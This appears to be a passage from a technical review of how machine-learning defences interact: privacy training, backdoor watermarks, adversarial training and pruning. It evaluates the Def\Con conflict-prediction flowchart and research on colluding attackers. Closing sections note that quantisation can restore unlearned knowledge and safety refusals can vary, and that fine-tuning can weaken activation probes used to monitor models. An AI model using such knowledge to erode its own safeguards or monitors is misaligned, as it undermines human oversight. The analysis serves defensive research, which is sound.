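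Finding out which rows tolerate rounding requires test runs on the private data, and the results can leak information. DPQuant therefore adds noise to these measurements and counts them against the privacy budget. This one choice uses little of the budget, but in any joint search that compares settings on private data, each comparison leaves less of it for training.

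## Predicting which defences will conflict

Eleven defences form 55 possible pairs and 165 possible sets of three. Szyller and Asokan had to train more than 1,000 models to examine six pairs, so testing every combination is rarely practical. A rule that could predict conflicts from a short description of each defence would save much of that work. Vasisht Duddu, N. Asokan and co-authors have proposed such rules for the side effects of a single defence, for conflicts between defences, and for attacks that make one another more effective.

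### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

A defence against one risk often raises or lowers another. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) surveys these side effects and conjectures that overfitting and memorisation cause them. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns single records. For a record with input x and label y, the survey measures it as

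$$\text{mem}=\Pr[f(x)=y\mid\text{trained with the record}]-\Pr[f(x)=y\mid\text{trained without it}].$$

A backdoor watermark depends on the model having a high memorisation score for the watermark's triggers. On CIFAR-10, the watermarked model gave 97% of the triggers their planted label, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so its memorisation score for them averaged about 0.87. Private training reduced that average to about 0.02.

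The survey lists eight factors that influence overfitting or memorisation, such as the size of the training set, the number of weights, and how many rare kinds of example the data contains. For each defence and each risk, it records which factors correlate with success, and whether they do so positively or negatively. To predict a defence's side effect on another risk, a designer looks up how the defence changes a factor, then how that factor affects the risk.

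A designer who adds private training should expect to lose some robustness. Private training makes the loss less smooth and leaves the training examples closer to the points where the model changes its answer, and both changes make adversarial examples easier to find.

The factors do not always agree. Adversarial training changes at least three that matter for membership inference.

| Effect of adversarial training | Membership inference becomes |
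|---|---|
| The model treats training images and new images more differently | Easier |
| Training images lie further from the points where the answer changes | Harder |
| The model relies more on patterns that hold across datasets | Harder |

In experiments cited in the survey, adversarial training made membership inference easier, but a designer who only counted the factors would have predicted the opposite. The designer also has to judge which factor matters most, which is difficult for a combination nobody has tested. The survey also reports that overfitting seems to make one privacy attack less effective, for reasons nobody has explained.

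Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a summary of this research, reports that Duddu, Szyller and Asokan used their guideline to predict two untested side effects and confirmed both by experiment. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guesses about whether each risk would rise or fall would both be right a quarter of the time.

The survey also led to Amulet, an open-source library for evaluating such side effects. (A different project, also called Amulet, is a scheme for running models in protected hardware.) Such a library is useful when the factors give conflicting predictions, because the designer then has to run the experiment.

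### Four questions about a pair of defences

Def\Con, the technique that Duddu and colleagues propose in their work on combining defences, asks whether one defence will stop another from working. It requires no experiments. The designer puts the two defences in the order in which they act and answers up to four questions:

1. Do both act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If so, go to question 2, and otherwise to question 3.
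2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, it will probably overwrite the earlier one, and the verdict is a conflict. If it changes only some records or answers, or nothing at all, the verdict is no conflict.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness in the model? If not, there is no conflict.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, there is a conflict.

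Suppose a designer wants to combine a backdoor watermark with private training using DP-SGD. The watermark goes into the data before training and DP-SGD acts during training, so the designer skips to question 3. The watermark relies on a weakness in the model, its tendency to memorise a hidden pattern. DP-SGD removes that weakness as a side effect of limiting the influence of unusual records. The designer therefore predicts a conflict, which matches the experiments.

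Radioactive data, the invisible mark spread over many training images, gets the same answers and verdict, but it survived private training. Duddu and colleagues explain that its marked images resemble ordinary ones, so DP-SGD does not suppress them as it does outliers. Question 3 covers only whether a defence relies on a weakness, so it does not distinguish a mark that depends on a few strange records from one that depends on thousands of nearly normal ones.

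The appendix gives a slightly different version of question 2, in which defences conflict only if both change everything. Suppose a supplier watermarks a few images and then replaces the whole dataset with synthetic data to protect privacy. Only the flowchart predicts a conflict in this case, and it is the better guide because replacing the images is likely to remove the watermarks.

### Three or more defences

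For larger sets, Duddu and colleagues check the defences in pairs. If several act at the same stage, the procedure tries each order and discards any in which a defence conflicts with the one before it. It then treats the remaining sequence as a single defence and compares it with those at the other stages. The procedure rejects the set if it finds any conflict.

A designer who uses the flowchart does not need to search through the possible orders of defences. Within a stage, the answer to question 2 depends only on what the later defence changes, so a sequence passes only if every defence after the first makes limited changes or none. Each stage can therefore hold at most one defence that changes everything, and it must come first.

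Duddu and colleagues tested five sets of three defences, all built from pairs that had already worked. They concluded that three defences can be combined effectively, but the evidence is mixed. In one set, the error in the model's explanations of its answers was 0.96 on clothing images, compared with 0.12 when explanations were used alone. Two other sets, which use different defences against backdoors, have results on that dataset that are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

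Pairwise checks also miss shortages that appear only when all the defences run together. If three defences each add 4 ms and the system has 10 ms to spare, any two fit but all three do not. Duddu and colleagues note that the latencies of separate defences add up, but their procedure does not include a latency limit.

### How often the rule was right

A simpler alternative rule is that two defences conflict if they act at the same stage and are compatible otherwise. Duddu and colleagues checked both rules against eight pairs of defences from earlier work and 30 pairs they tested themselves.

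They scored the rules by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares:

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\text{compatible pairs recognised}}{\text{all compatible pairs}}+\frac{\text{conflicts recognised}}{\text{all conflicts}}\right).$$

Averaging the accuracy on compatible pairs with the accuracy on conflicting pairs prevents a rule from scoring well merely because most pairs are compatible. On the eight known pairs, for example, Def\Con correctly classified four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicts, so its score is (80% + 100%)/2 = 90%.

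| Rule and test | Compatible pairs recognised | Conflicts recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different stages, known pairs | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| Def\Con, known pairs | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| Different stages, new pairs | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |
| Def\Con, new pairs | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| Def\Con, new pairs after tuning | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

The often-quoted 86% comes from the last row. After the first comparison, Duddu and colleagues adjusted the settings of the conflicting pairs to see whether the conflicts would disappear. One conflict did, which made a wrong prediction correct. The simpler rule's 36% predates this adjustment, but the same change would raise it only to about 37%.

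The simpler rule is a weak baseline because it identified no conflicts. A rule that called every pair compatible would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, and Def\Con also beats that, by 31 to 36 points on the new pairs.

### Why the known pairs prove little

Duddu and colleagues refined Def\Con using the same earlier literature that supplied the eight known pairs, so a high score on those pairs shows that the rule fits the cases it was designed around. Six of the eight come from Szyller and Asokan's experiments, so they share the same small networks and thresholds.

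One of the seven correct predictions is also doubtful. It is for two methods that alter the training data, one for fairness and one for privacy. Duddu and colleagues get the correct result by saying that both methods make limited changes, but in their definition they give synthetic data for privacy or fairness as an example of changing the whole dataset. Under that definition, the rule wrongly predicts a conflict. Def\Con would then be right on six of the eight pairs, with a balanced accuracy of 80%.

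Def\Con predicts that adversarial training will conflict with a backdoor watermark by suppressing it. The prediction counts as correct because the two defences do conflict, but in the original experiment the watermark survived and the model became less robust. An engineer who trusted the prediction would check the watermark, find it intact and might ship a model that is easier to fool.

Thakkar and colleagues later removed most of that damage by making the triggers from stronger adversarial examples. The triggers still rely on a weakness that adversarial training reduces, so the answers to the four questions stay the same and Def\Con still predicts a conflict. It cannot account for the size of the changes, although Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the size can decide the outcome.

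### What the new pairs show

The 30 new pairs are a better test of the rule because Duddu and colleagues fixed it before running the experiments. They used two datasets of small images, one of clothing and one of faces, and trained each model five times. They counted a pair as a conflict if either defence did clearly worse in combination than alone on at least one dataset.

All five conflicts that Def\Con caught are versions of the same one. In each, the earlier defence is a watermark made from a backdoor, and the later one is designed to remove backdoors. Most engineers would expect trouble there without a flowchart. The three other conflicts were less obvious, and Def\Con missed all of them:

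- Training a model to treat men and women equally made dataset inference fail to identify a stolen copy. Duddu and colleagues suggest that fairness training moves the points where the model changes its answer, which the test depends on.
- Watermarking the data weakened a second watermark, which the serving software adds by altering some of the model's answers. Different settings brought this result back within the normal range.
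- Pruning a model to remove backdoors undid its adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 77% to 46% on clothing and from 37% to zero on faces.

In the first two cases, the earlier defence harmed the later one. The watermark that weakened adversarial training was also the earlier defence. Def\Con cannot find such conflicts because it identifies conflicts only through questions about what the later defence does to the earlier one.

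The pruning result matters most for cross-layer design because it combines a defence added by the training team with a later change to the finished model. Def\Con classes the pair as compatible because adversarial training does not rely on a weakness. But ordinary pruning can also reduce robust accuracy, as the compression experiments showed. The size of this loss needs checking, since something else may have gone wrong in the experiment. Ordinary accuracy rose to about that of an undefended model, whereas pruning alone had lowered it.

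A designer can therefore put more trust in a warning from Def\Con than in an approval. All five warnings on the new pairs were right, while three of the 25 approvals (12%) were wrong before tuning. A system with four defences contains six pairs. If each approval had an independent 12% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one hidden conflict would be

$$1-0.88^6\approx 54\%.$$

This is only a rough guide, because the pairs of defences in a real system are not a random sample of those tested. But it suggests that approving every pair by analysis alone is not enough to approve the system.

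### Missing tests and missing measures

Duddu and colleagues did not evaluate ten pairs in which both defences act during training. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten, because each of these defences changes the whole model. None of the 38 pairs they evaluated received that verdict at question 2, so that part of the rule remains untested.

A verdict that two defences conflict may mean only that their standard versions cannot be used together. Duddu and colleagues' own survey includes methods that combine adversarial training with private training by rewriting the training procedure. A company willing to adapt its defences might reject a workable combination if it assumed the verdict also applied to modified versions.

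Neither list of tested pairs includes private training followed by pruning, although both defences were among the 11 selected for the study. A company that wanted a private model on a small device could well need that pair.

The experiments are also noisy, so they could have missed some conflicts. In one pair, an attacker's backdoor worked 40% of the time on faces after pruning, compared with 9% when pruning was the only defence. Duddu and colleagues still counted the pair as compatible, presumably because the results varied so much between runs.

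Def\Con's prediction also does not depend on ordinary accuracy, energy or latency. A pair of defences can therefore pass all four questions and still be too slow for the product. Duddu and colleagues define a combination as viable if the defences work and accuracy remains acceptable, but they leave predicting viability to future work.

### Attacks that help one another

Attacks, like defences, can interact. Someone searching for an adversarial example may send a model thousands of queries and discard the answers. Those answers are useful to someone who wants to copy the model, so the two attackers could share one set of queries.

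*SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of common factors to two kinds of cooperation between attackers. In the first, an attacker who poisons the training data may make the model memorise more, which helps later attacks on privacy. In the second, an attacker who queries the finished model may learn something another attacker needs, such as what the training data looks like.

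The guideline predicts that the first attack will help the second if what the first changes matches what the second needs. This agrees with the published results that Duddu, He and colleagues collected from 28 papers on poisoning and 12 on attacks against finished models. They then tested five new cases, and the table gives one result for each. In the table, "make-up" means the proportions of different groups in the training data.

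| First attack | Second attack and measure | Second attack alone | With the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Copying the model: answers that match the original's | 66.6% | 40.1% |
| Copying the model | Inferring the data's make-up: correct guesses | 70.0% | 99.0% |
| Reconstructing training records | Membership inference: members found with few false alarms | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Reconstructing training records | Inferring a personal attribute: AUC | 0.69 | 0.74 |
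| Reconstructing training records | Inferring the data's make-up: correct guesses | 63.4% | 87.7% |

All five results went in the direction the guideline predicted, including the finding that poisoning hinders copying. That case is the only one of the five that links an attack during training with one on the finished model, so the new experiments contain no example of an attack at one stage strengthening an attack at another. The evidence for such strengthening comes from the earlier papers.

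Even the poisoning result needs careful interpretation, because poisoning also damaged the original model. The original's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 62.2% to 33.7%, while the copy's fell from 56.1% to 34.8%, leaving the copy slightly more accurate than the original. The two models also gave the same answer less often, which is better evidence that copying became harder, but a less damaging form of poisoning would give a clearer test.

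The gains from reconstructed records also vary. On a second dataset, membership inference found at most about three more members in every 1,000. On both datasets, it did worse when reconstructed records made up 75% of the replaced data than when they made up 50%, probably because the reconstructions contain errors. These three tests also assume the first attacker can see inside the model. Duddu, He and colleagues point out that an attacker with that much access may need no help.

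When attackers cooperate, the success rates in the general design problem are not independent. A company that measures how often each attack works alone may underestimate the harm when one attack makes another easier. For the same reason, a defence that limits copying may also protect the privacy of the training data, so testing it only against copying could understate its value.

The framework leaves out side channels, hardware faults and inputs designed to waste energy, on the grounds that researchers have not sufficiently studied how these connect with other attacks. These attacks most involve the serving software and the hardware. A company could use the guideline to think about data and models, but would have to work out for itself whether a timing leak helps someone steal the weights.

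### Applying the questions to unlearning and quantisation

Duddu and colleagues did not test Def\Con on language models. Unlearning followed by quantisation would be a useful test case, because quantising several models to 4 bits restored much of what they had apparently forgotten. The questions about what a later step changes still make sense here, even though quantisation is not a defence.

If both steps count as coming after training, the designer goes to question 2. Quantisation rounds weights throughout the model, so the designer would predict a conflict. That prediction is right for most of the methods tested at 4 bits. It is wrong at 8 bits, where rounding did almost no harm, because question 2 does not distinguish fine rounding from coarse. The designer would also wrongly reject SURE, whose changes largely survived at 4 bits.

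The verdict also depends on how the designer classifies unlearning. Unlearning adjusts the weights through gradient updates, so it could reasonably count as part of training. The two steps would then belong to different stages, and the designer would go to question 3. Unlearning does not rely on a weakness, so the verdict would change to no conflict. Two engineers could therefore apply the rule correctly to the same system and reach opposite verdicts.

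The same problem arises with refusals learned in safety training. Depending on the classification, the rule would either warn about every quantised build or approve them all, even though the measured effect varied between builds.

### Applying them to a probe on a retrained model

The order of events makes it difficult to predict conflicts involving a probe that reads a model's activations. In a diagram of the system, training comes before the probe. Def\Con finds no conflict because the two are at different stages and training does not rely on a weakness that the probe removes. That answer is sensible when the company trains the probe, but it may not hold later.

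When the company later fine-tunes the model, the existing probe becomes the earlier defence. If the designer counts both the probe and the fine-tuning as steps after training, they will predict a conflict under question 2, because fine-tuning can change the whole model. That prediction is useful, since fine-tuning made some probes much less accurate. But the designer would also predict a conflict for quantisation, which rarely did serious damage to probes.

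The company should therefore repeat the questions after each update, in the order the changes happened. A predicted conflict is a reason to test and repair the probe, but not necessarily to remove it.
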